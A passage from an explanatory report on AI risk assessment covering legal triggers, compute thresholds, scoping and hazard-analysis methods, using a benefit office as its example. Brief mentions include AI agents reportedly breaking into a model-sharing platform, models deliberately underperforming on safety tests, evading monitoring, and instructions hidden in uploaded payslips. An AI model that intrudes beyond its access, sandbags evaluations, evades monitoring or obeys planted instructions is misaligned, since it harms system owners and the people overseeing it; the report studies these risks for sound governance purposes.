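If the developer plans to let its model run programs on users' computers, for example, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing that feature. If it learns that outsiders have found a way to get much better hacking results from the existing model, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report. Developers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

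The developer decides what counts as "material" and has commercial reasons to define it narrowly. The Code therefore also requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk identified.

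The reference model must normally have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full assessment. The newer model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no difference between the two models that would increase the risk, and foresee no materially different route to harm. A model that qualifies doesn't need evaluation by independent outside experts for the risk in question. This saves work on minor variants, but it means developers can skip more demanding tests partly on the basis of lightweight benchmarks.

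The six-month rule also might not cover the model that the benefit office uses, because public bodies often keep older, cheaper models for years, and an older model may no longer be among its developer's most capable. The developer would still have to act on an incident or new evidence, but it would have no regular deadline to check for either.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on important federal benefits, but they can rebut the presumption in writing. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and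 complete an impact assessment, then update the assessment periodically. The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memorandum doesn't bind the state and county offices that handle many American benefit claims.

California has separate rules for frontier developers and for businesses that use AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the assessments they made under that framework. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law specifies when developers must disclose their assessments, but largely lets them decide how thorough those assessments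 are.

Under California's privacy regulations, many businesses must complete a risk assessment before they use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing or jobs. They must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to California's frontier law and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

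Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required organisations using AI for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing to complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. In 2025, before these duties took effect, the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump criticised the law in an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An organisation in Colorado should check the law's current text before relying on the original duties.

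| Rule | Trigger | Who decides whether it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian federal policy | Any of eight risks rates medium or higher; later, a material change | Assessing officer, with an approving officer's agreement | Full assessment, a changed plan or no deployment |
| Canadian federal directive | An automated system makes or supports an administrative decision; later, a scheduled review or a change in functions or scope | The department | Published questionnaire, with safeguards that depend on the impact level |
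| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The system is high-risk (from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products) | The provider, under national supervision | Continuous risk management |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | First use of most listed high-risk systems by a public body or certain private users; later, a relevant change | The organisation using the system, relying partly on the provider's classification | Fundamental rights impact assessment, with results sent to the authority |
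| GDPR, Article 35 | Use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people | The organisation responsible for the data | Data protection impact assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | Market release; later, anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Full systemic risk assessment |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency plans a high-impact use | The agency, starting from a list of presumed uses | Testing and an impact assessment before use |
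| California frontier law | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer, under thresholds set by law | Published summary of catastrophic risk assessments |
| California privacy regulations | Automated technology for significant decisions about people; later, a material change or three years | The business | Risk assessment |
| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | AI use in important decisions; later, each year or a substantial modification | The organisation using the system | Impact assessment |

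## How can an organisation decide when no rule decides for it?

Many uses of AI fall outside every rule in that table. A charity that uses a language model to rank requests for emergency grants may have no legal duty to assess the system. Organisations that do have a duty still face choices, such as how many old claims to test or whether to interview claimants.

The usual advice is to be proportionate, which means putting more work into assessing systems that could do more harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes proportionality among the principles of risk management. It is also a principle of EU law, under which legislation must not go further than its aims require. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that the AI Act breaks this principle because its fixed categories rest on thin evidence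 and ignore benefits, so it regulates some uses too heavily and others too lightly. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, supported Ebers's paper and has an interest in the claim that some uses are regulated too heavily. The claim that others are regulated too lightly is a useful warning to any organisation that thinks a use must be safe because no law lists it.

Proportionality is slightly circular, because an organisation has to know something about a risk before it can decide how closely to study it. One way to start is to ask what the assessment might change.

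### What an assessment is worth

A full assessment is worth its cost when it could change a decision. If the benefit office would launch the same system with the same safeguards whatever the assessors found, their work would protect nobody. Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before deciding the "value of information". A simple version is:

value of assessment = probability of changing the decision × loss avoided − cost of assessment

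A changed decision could mean dropping the system, but also adding a safeguard, such as manual calculation of irregular incomes. The loss avoided is what remains after subtracting the cost of the change. Here are two cases with invented figures:

| | Benefit office | Room-booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of changing the decision | 5% | 1% |
| Loss avoided if it changes | $2,000,000 | $10,000 |
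| Expected saving | $100,000 | $100 |
| Cost of a full assessment | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Value of the assessment | +$40,000 | −$59,900 |

The answer for the room-booking assistant does not depend on the probability estimate, because even an assessment that was certain to change the decision would save only $10,000, a sixth of its cost. The answer for the benefit office is less certain, because it changes if the probability is below 3%. An official who guessed 2% instead of 5% would reject the assessment, and hardly anyone could tell which guess was better.

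The office can also value the work in parts. Suppose that running 500 old claims through the model costs $10,000 and has a 2% chance of changing the decision, while the remaining $50,000 of work adds another 3%. After subtracting costs, the test is worth $30,000 and the rest $10,000. It makes sense to run the test first and then reconsider the rest. If the model misreads one payslip in five, the office may already know enough to change its plan.

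The office should also assess the system before it signs the contract, because even alarming findings may change little once it has committed to three years and the minister has announced a launch date.

### Where the formula misleads

The office has to guess the numbers that the assessment would reveal. A team that trusts its model will think bad news unlikely, skip the assessment and perhaps never discover its mistake. It is safer to work out the break-even probability, 3% in this case, and ask someone outside the team whether the true probability could plausibly be higher.

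Rare, extreme losses can also outweigh all the others. Suppose the assessment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a fault that would stop payments to thousands of households for months and cause a loss of $100 million. That chance adds $100,000 to the assessment's value, as much as all the ordinary losses together. It would add $10,000 if the chance were one in ten thousand and $1 million if it were one in a hundred, and the office has no data for choosing among these probabilities.

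The problem is worse for frontier models. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of preventing a loss that large would justify spending $10 million. I would treat this as a reason to do a serious assessment, but I wouldn't use it to set the budget.

Finally, the people who pay for an assessment are often not those the system might harm. Suppose that $1,700,000 of the $2,000,000 loss falls on claimants, through debts and evictions, and only $300,000 on the office, through appeals and compensation. An office that counted only its own losses would get 5% × $300,000 − $60,000 = −$45,000 and skip the assessment. It has to count everyone's losses, and even then a dollar total understates the harm to poor households, for whom a missing $500 can mean losing their home.

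Some harms shouldn't be weighed against a system's benefits. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a voluntary method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation that follows it can reject a system early as incompatible with human rights, without having to assess it further.

### Features that call for more depth

Because the numbers are so uncertain, it is often more practical to look for features of a system that would make them large. HUDERIA starts with a short analysis of the system and its setting and then a triage, so that the full method is "not onerous for minimal or low-risk AI systems". Assessors consider the probability of each harm and three parts of its severity: how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, and whether anyone can undo it.

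The number of people harmed can mislead assessors if they look at it alone. HUDERIA suggests accounting for both grave harm to a few people and mild harm to many. Assessors also consider exposure, the share of a group that the system harms. HUDERIA gives an example close to the benefit office, in which people of low socio-economic status may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits.

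The same harm may also be harder for vulnerable people to reverse. A household with savings can wait three months for an appeal, but one without savings may lose its home before it wins.

The more serious or harder to reverse the harm, and the more numerous or vulnerable the people exposed, the greater the loss an assessment might prevent. Autonomy can increase that loss too. If the model sent out refusals by itself, no caseworker would see them first, and it could repeat one mistake thousands of times before anybody noticed.

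Novelty mainly affects the other half of the formula. An assessment is more likely to change an organisation's mind if the organisation has no experience of the system, or if nobody has already assessed a closely similar one. If a neighbouring benefit office had assessed the same model on similar claims, this office could concentrate on the differences, such as how many drafts its caseworkers check in an hour. An assessment of the same model in a bank would help much less.

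International standards support this approach in outline. ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives guidance on how and when to assess the effects of AI systems on individuals and societies. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a guide to the standard by the law firm CMS, organisations should set criteria for high-risk, sensitive or restricted uses and decide who must approve them.

The organisation still has to choose its own cut-off. HUDERIA, for instance, leaves the method of combining severity and probability to the authorities or the project team. It is best to set the cut-off before anyone has a project to defend. The benefit office might require a full assessment of any AI system that can reduce someone's income, acts without a person checking, or makes mistakes that take more than a month to correct. Other systems would get a one-page screening. This is cruder than the formula, but an enthusiastic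 project team would find it harder to bend.

HUDERIA also has "zero questions" for deciding whether to build or use a system at all. They include whether existing tools and procedures would do the job better, and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to manage the risks. An organisation that answers them honestly could reject a bad project in a single meeting.

### How screening goes wrong

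The people who fill in a screening form often want the project to go ahead. They know the system best, which is a good reason to ask them, but a high rating could mean months of extra work for them.

Anthropic (2026), itself a leading AI developer, states in a policy proposal written mainly for the US government that "self-assessment is not enough" and calls for independent evaluators to review developers' risk assessments. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator. To counter this, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The benefit office could do something similar on a small scale by not letting project teams choose who reviews their forms.

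A team can also get a low rating by counting safeguards that don't exist yet, as the pilot version of the Australian tool allowed. If the model drafts 400 wrongful refusals a year and caseworkers catch 90% of them, 40 households lose money they should have received, but that number rises to 200 if tired caseworkers catch only half. The screening should leave out the 90% figure until someone has measured how many errors caseworkers catch.

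The opposite mistake is to assess everything. Full assessments of 50 minor tools like the room-booking assistant would cost the office $3 million, more than the $2 million loss it might avoid by assessing the benefits model. Staff who fill in dozens of unnecessary forms may also start copying their answers from the last one, even when a system needs careful assessment. A list of exempt uses would help, provided that an exemption ends when the use changes. For example, the room-booking assistant would lose its exemption if it started reading people's calendars to decide who needed a room most, because those calendars would include medical appointments.

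These criticisms rest more on arguments about incentives than on measurements of how often screening fails. GAO's audit covered assessments that agencies had carried out, so it can't show how many risky projects a screening wrongly lets through. An organisation could measure this itself. Each year, the benefit office could pick 20 projects rated low-risk at random and have outsiders rate them again without seeing the original scores. If the outsiders rated four of them high-risk, the office would have good reason to distrust its screening.

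### Training compute as a trigger for frontier models

Lawmakers trying to identify the riskiest general-purpose models often start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, which is a great advantage because there is no finished model to test at that point. The research group Epoch AI describes training compute as a useful proxy for a model's capabilities.

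The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission can also place a model under those rules on other grounds, including benchmark results. California's frontier law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

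On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed information that weakens the case for the higher figure (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports the main point, that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. The total includes the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶.

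A trigger at 10²⁶ alone would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and added that because of reliance on this threshold, regulation did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. This is less of a problem for the EU, because a model that uses fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

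That margin may not last. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, well below the EU's threshold.

Meanwhile, cheaper hardware and larger budgets push more models over any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds. But a higher threshold would miss even more of the efficient models, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

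Anthropic has proposed a compromise in which the rules would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt small companies, even those that build a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as training gets cheaper. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper in favour of compute thresholds, likewise recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures.

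### Testing what the model can do

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan sees drawbacks in this. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on pretraining alone could also encourage developers to do more of the later training, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather test the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, and also measure how much AI contributes to developing new AI.

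Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual trigger" for the EU. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it is an outside expert's proposal and not Commission policy. It combines tests of general capability with safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for harmful output or behaviour. The screening has two stages:

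- Every general-purpose model takes fairly cheap capability tests, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control.
- Models that score above a set capability level, raise a red flag or are meant for a high-risk field go on to more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Tests of a model's capabilities and safety measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they are less dependable. Vanschoren concedes that safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some harms, and that developers might game them or have a model underperform on purpose. Ho and colleagues note that most capability benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months because models reach the top scores. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities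 relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Vanschoren recommends reviewing the benchmarks and thresholds about every six months.

The design also has a gap, because a model with modest general abilities may never reach the second stage. Vanschoren argues for safety benchmarks partly because such a model can still be dangerous. Suppose a developer trains a small model further on virology papers and describes it as a general research assistant. It might use little compute, score poorly on general tests and show no sign of manipulation, and so never be tested for biological weapons risks. Knowing what was in the training data should be enough reason for the developer to run those tests.

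## How is the scope of an assessment set?

Once the benefit office has decided on a full assessment, it has to set the scope before anyone looks for hazards. The scope states what the assessors will study, which uses and misuses they will consider, whose harms they will count and over what period, and what they will compare the results with. It also records their assumptions and exclusions. Two teams could assess the same drafting model without making mistakes and still reach opposite conclusions because they had set different scopes.

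### Model, system, use or company

Assessors can study the language model by itself, a system a supplier built on it, one organisation's use of that system, or the whole company that develops the model.

| Unit | What the assessors examine | Risks they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's abilities and tendencies, such as how well it reads payslips and how easily people can manipulate it | Caseworkers' habits and the effects of a refusal on a household |
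| System | The model with its instructions, the document upload and the screen that shows the draft | How rushed caseworkers use that screen, and which claimants are close to eviction |
| Use | The system in this office, with its staff, claimants and appeals | Risks inside the developer before release, and one error striking many offices at once |
| Company | All of a developer's models, including unreleased ones, and how its staff use and guard them | What happens at any particular customer |

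It is hard to predict how many wrongful refusals caseworkers will catch, because results differ between studies of people working with AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to review court rulings against parties who had not responded to a claim. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers to hard questions adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. Overreliance seemed to be less of a problem when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, so the office might catch more errors if caseworkers calculated the income before opening the draft. Testing the model alone would not show which group the office's caseworkers resemble.

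The City of Amsterdam built an algorithm, Smart Check, to select applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. According to the city's entry in a Dutch public register, the algorithm used 15 data points and an employee checked the results. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city found bias in tests and revised the algorithm, but a live pilot still showed some bias, including against women, and the city abandoned the system.

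*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) distinguishes the severity of a model's flaws, which testers can rate without knowing where the model will be used, from the risk in a particular setting. Its scale rates a flaw as less severe if someone has to manipulate the model deliberately to trigger it. Following instructions hidden in a payslip would therefore count as a comparatively mild flaw, but it could be one of the worst in the benefit office, where strangers upload documents and get money if they are approved.

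Pinacho-Davidson advises organisations that rent models from large companies to focus on their own applications, because they can inspect those. This is good advice for the office, but it misses some risks. If 30 offices use the same model, a single misreading of shift pay could cause refusals in all of them in the same week, and each office would count only its own. Harm could also start inside the developer, before any customer has access to the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses that kind of risk at the company level for four developers.

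The office should therefore assess its own use and ask the supplier for test results on the model and the system. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risks can be missed where components from different companies meet, because there is no standard way to list these dependencies or divide responsibility for them. For example, the software that turns a photographed payslip into text could drop a decimal point before the text reaches the model.

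### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles describe a use precisely by writing an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which a vehicle should work. The idea came from the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research group of carmakers, according to NIST's *Operating Envelope Specification supports automated driving safety measurement*. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the examples of a slow shuttle on set urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. From these domains, engineers can tell that they must test the shuttle with cyclists but needn't test the motorway system in snow.

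Khlaaf took the concept from *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* by Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) and adapted it to AI in general, with five categories:

| Category | What it covers | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field and the intended use | Drafting decisions on benefit claims |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a role, including the people whom the data describe | Caseworkers, claimants and the supplier |
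| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Uploaded payslips, or the screen that shows the draft |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as disability, language, class and migration status | Claimants with payslips in another language |
| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Claimants' records and the benefits budget |

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and ask what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's examples combines health care, training data and race. A skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers in people with darker skin if its training data don't properly represent them.

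Khlaaf also lists nine roles that a human in the process might have, including correcting the system, bearing accountability and adding "friction". The office should say which of these it expects of its caseworkers, because caseworkers who sign decisions only to bear accountability won't catch many misread payslips. Khlaaf's protected characteristics don't include irregular income, so the office would have to add shift workers itself. Khlaaf encourages organisations to extend the categories in this way.

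A system can still process cases outside the domain described for it. A language model will probably draft a decision for a self-employed fisherman even if the office has tested it only on employees' payslips. The office therefore needs a clerk or software to send such claims elsewhere.

### Can anyone assess a general-purpose model?

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without an operational design domain, and compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, because the same fault can have different causes and consequences in a hospital than in a benefits office.

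The international standard for describing these domains, *Road Vehicles*, applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves only under certain conditions. If a vehicle can drive itself everywhere, its domain is "unlimited", which doesn't help testers decide what to leave out. Testers have the same difficulty with an AI model that its developer sells for almost any task.

In the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues nevertheless ask developers to assess models. Developers must take into account the systems and software that they can reasonably foresee others building a model into. They must also describe the model's past and expected use, explain their assumptions about how others will integrate it, and test it with tools like those it will have in practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to the European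 Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Code covers only systemic risks. It names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others. Testers checking whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen need to know what a determined novice could get out of it. Whether the model also drafts benefit decisions hardly matters for that test. An operational design domain would be a poor guide here, because an attacker will ignore the conditions for which the developer built the model. The Code instead requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it.

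Khlaaf's argument is much stronger for harms that depend on local details. A developer could follow the Code perfectly and learn nothing about rent arrears, because it can't foresee how this office treats shift pay or how many drafts a caseworker signs in an hour. Manipulation is an intermediate case, because developers can measure how persuasive a model is, but the harm depends on who talks to it, for how long and about what. Model-level assessment can therefore work for a short list of severe harms if a developer can foresee how they would come about, but it can't establish that a model is safe for every use.

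### Misuse and the people affected

The office intends the model to draft decisions on new claims, but staff may use it in other ways. A caseworker with a backlog might paste in appeal letters, or a manager might rank caseworkers by how often they disagree with the drafts. Ziosi and colleagues say that scoping should cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. The office could start by asking caseworkers how they would be tempted to use the model when short of time.

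An assessment can reach opposite results depending on which people it counts. Suppose caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse 120 claims a year, 10 of them from shift workers. With the model, the total falls to 40, but all 40 come from shift workers. Assessors who counted all claimants together would report that wrongful refusals had fallen by two-thirds, and would miss that they had quadrupled among shift workers unless they also counted that group separately.

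A system can also harm people who never use it. Ziosi and colleagues describe an engineering standard that, for self-driving vehicles, lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates alongside drivers. The benefit office's list might include claimants' children, landlords and the charities that help with appeals.

### Period and baseline

Caseworkers may check every figure in the first weeks because the system is new, but check much less after seeing hundreds of correct drafts. Evictions also come months after refusals, so assessors who looked only at the first three months could count many refusals and almost no evictions.

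Developers face a similar problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that comparing a new model with existing ones at release doesn't show how much harm the new model could cause later.

The baseline is the level of harm to expect without the system. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that an organisation replacing an existing process with AI must compare the two, but that the correct answers needed for this are often unavailable because outcomes are late, unknowable or expensive to establish. The office, for example, doesn't know how many mistakes caseworkers already make, because many wrongly refused claimants never appeal. It could estimate the number by asking specialists to decide a random sample of last year's claims again.

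If the sample implied that caseworkers wrongly refused 120 households a year, a system with 40 wrongful refusals after checking would spare 80 households, and one with 200 would harm 80 more. An office that assumed its caseworkers never made mistakes would count both systems as harmful.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible baselines for frontier models: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose 30% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a new model, compared with 10% without modern AI, 27% with the developer's previous model, and 30% with a competitor's model. The new model's uplift, or the increase in people's ability to cause harm, is then 20, 3 or 0 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

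Small increases in risk can add up. If each of five releases adds 3 points to the risk of the one before, the total increase is 15 points, although no single assessment reported an increase of more than 3. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this and finds that developers don't consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI systems.

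It can be reasonable to compare a new model with a competitor's, because if people can already get the same help elsewhere, costly safeguards on one more model may achieve little. Williams and colleagues found that at least 6 of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to such comparisons. But developers can't easily verify a competitor's capabilities or safeguards. Accidents such as bad health advice also become more common as more people use risky models, even if the newest one is no worse than the rest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points to the further danger that each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

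A developer could avoid much of this by reporting uplift both over what was available at a fixed date before modern AI and over the models available today. The first comparison would show how much the risk has grown, and the second would show how much risk the developer could prevent by withholding the new model.

### Assumptions and exclusions

Assessors can sometimes check an assumption with arithmetic. If the office assumes that caseworkers spend ten minutes checking each draft, 40,000 claims a year will take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. If the office has budgeted for only two, assessors can tell that the assumption is false before the system starts.

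An assessment needs to explain why it excludes a risk, because readers may otherwise assume that the risk is low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that AI developers generally justify their exclusions weakly. OpenAI and Meta, for example, publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the risks they leave out fail to meet them.

The benefit office's scope statement might read:

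> This assessment covers the use of version 3 of the supplier's language model to draft decisions on 40,000 benefit claims a year. Caseworkers check and sign each decision. The assessment includes foreseeable misuse by staff and claimants, and harm to claimants, their households and caseworkers over two years. The baseline is last year's procedure, in which caseworkers wrote every decision. We assume that caseworkers spend ten minutes checking each draft. We consulted caseworkers, claimants with irregular income, a housing charity and the supplier. We leave out fraud investigations, because staff will not have access to the model for them, and risks inside the model's developer, because we cannot inspect it.

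Consultation is useful only if it can change the scope statement. For instance, the office might have planned to study a six-month period, then extended it after the housing charity explained how long evictions take. The exclusions also have to remain true. If a manager later gives the fraud team access to the model, this assessment won't cover what the team does with it, and the office will have to revisit the scope.

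## How are hazards found and turned into scenarios?

Once the benefit office has set the scope, its assessors have to find out what could go wrong. They could meet and list whatever hazards people think of. Some leading AI developers seem to work roughly this way, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but Mylius found no systematic method in them for identifying hazards.

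Engineers in other industries have more structured methods. An assessor can start from a part of the system, a harm, a first error or a decision somebody has to make, and each starting point tends to reveal different problems. The result should be a full scenario, which for Touzet and colleagues names the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the safeguards that might work or fail, and the final harm.

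### Failure modes: one part at a time

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), assessors divide a system into parts. For each part, they write down how it could fail, what might cause the failure and what would happen next.

In the benefit office, the parts include the software that turns photographed payslips into text, the language model, the caseworker's screen and the refusal letter. The text software could read a 1 as a 7, turning weekly wages of $112 into $712. The model could treat a week of unusually high wages as normal. The screen could show the draft but require two more clicks to see the payslip, and the letter could leave out the deadline for appeals.

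This is a good way to find dull faults that nobody would bring up in a meeting. It is weaker at finding combinations of faults, because the assessors consider one part at a time. For example, a hidden payslip is only a nuisance on its own, but it becomes a more serious problem if the model also misreads it.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a harm and works backward to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). The assessors write the harm at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and then ask the same about each cause. They join causes with "and" if all of them must occur, and with "or" if any one is enough.

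For the benefit office, the harm at the top is that a household falls behind on rent after a wrongful refusal. Five events could contribute:

- M: the model misreads the household's income.
- S: the text software garbles the payslip.
- T: the caseworker has no time to check the draft.
- R: the caseworker has time, but trusts the draft and doesn't check it.
- H: the household can't cover the rent until the office corrects its mistake.

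The whole tree fits on one line:

arrears = (M or S) and (T or R) and H

From this the assessors can read off the smallest sets of events that lead to the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. The four sets are M-T-H, M-R-H, S-T-H and S-R-H. Better text software would break the two that contain S. Emergency payments to refused households would break all four, because every set contains H. The assessors can also see that if the office let the model send out refusals itself, two events would be enough to cause arrears, instead of three.

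An event tree runs forward from a first event, with a branch wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Here the first event is that the model drafts a wrongful refusal:

| Does the caseworker catch it? | Does the claimant appeal? | Does the appeal succeed before the rent is due? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Not needed | A correct decision after a short delay |
| No | Yes | Yes | Worry and paperwork, but the household pays its rent |
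| No | Yes | No | Arrears, with the missing money arriving later |
| No | No | Not applicable | Arrears, and the household never gets the money |

The last outcome is worse than the others, and assessors who only worked backward from rent arrears might have missed it. Engineers often combine the two methods in a "bow-tie" diagram, which has a fault tree to the left of a central event, an event tree to the right, and the safeguards marked on both sides.

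### STPA: instructions and feedback

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, is based on the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Assessors look for control problems, in which a person or program gives a wrong instruction or fails to give the right one, often because of poor information. Mylius describes four stages of the analysis.

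The assessors begin by naming the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In the benefit office, one loss is a household going without money it is entitled to, and the hazard is the office refusing an eligible claim. The assessors then restate the hazard as a rule that the office must not refuse an eligible claim.

Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what. Managers set targets and can pause the drafting system, caseworkers sign or correct the drafts, and the supplier updates the model. Information comes back as caseworkers' corrections, appeal results and daily totals.

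In the third stage, they take every instruction in the diagram and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the manager's power to pause the system, these might be:

| Problem | In the benefit office |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | The drafts wrongly refuse shift workers, and the manager lets the system run |
| The instruction itself causes harm | The manager pauses a system that is working well, and claims wait for weeks |
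| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The manager pauses the system after three months of successful appeals |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The manager restarts the system before the supplier has fixed the fault |

Finally, the assessors work out how each of these could come about. For example, a manager might let a faulty system run because they see only a chart of decisions per day, which looks excellent. Successful appeals might go to the legal department, whose records don't show which decisions the model drafted.

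The fault tree had no branch for this because nothing had failed. The lawyers filed their cases correctly, the chart was accurate and the office met its targets. An experienced analyst could add "the manager doesn't know" to the tree, but drawing a fault tree would not prompt them to do so.

STPA also misses things that a fault tree shows. It defines a hazard as a condition that leads to a loss under worst-case circumstances, so the assessors assume that a refused household has no savings and concentrate on preventing the refusal. The fault tree included the household's lack of money as an event like any other, which is how emergency payments turned out to be the only measure that breaks every path. The STPA table also doesn't show how many things have to go wrong together before anyone suffers. An office with time for both methods should use both.

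### Khlaaf's objection to hardware methods

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI because engineers designed them for hardware. Hardware parts fail at random, for instance when radiation upsets a component, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause, such as two parts of a program changing the same value at once, and recur until someone changes the design. With machine learning, designers don't even specify the behaviour directly, because they decide how the model learns but not what it learns.

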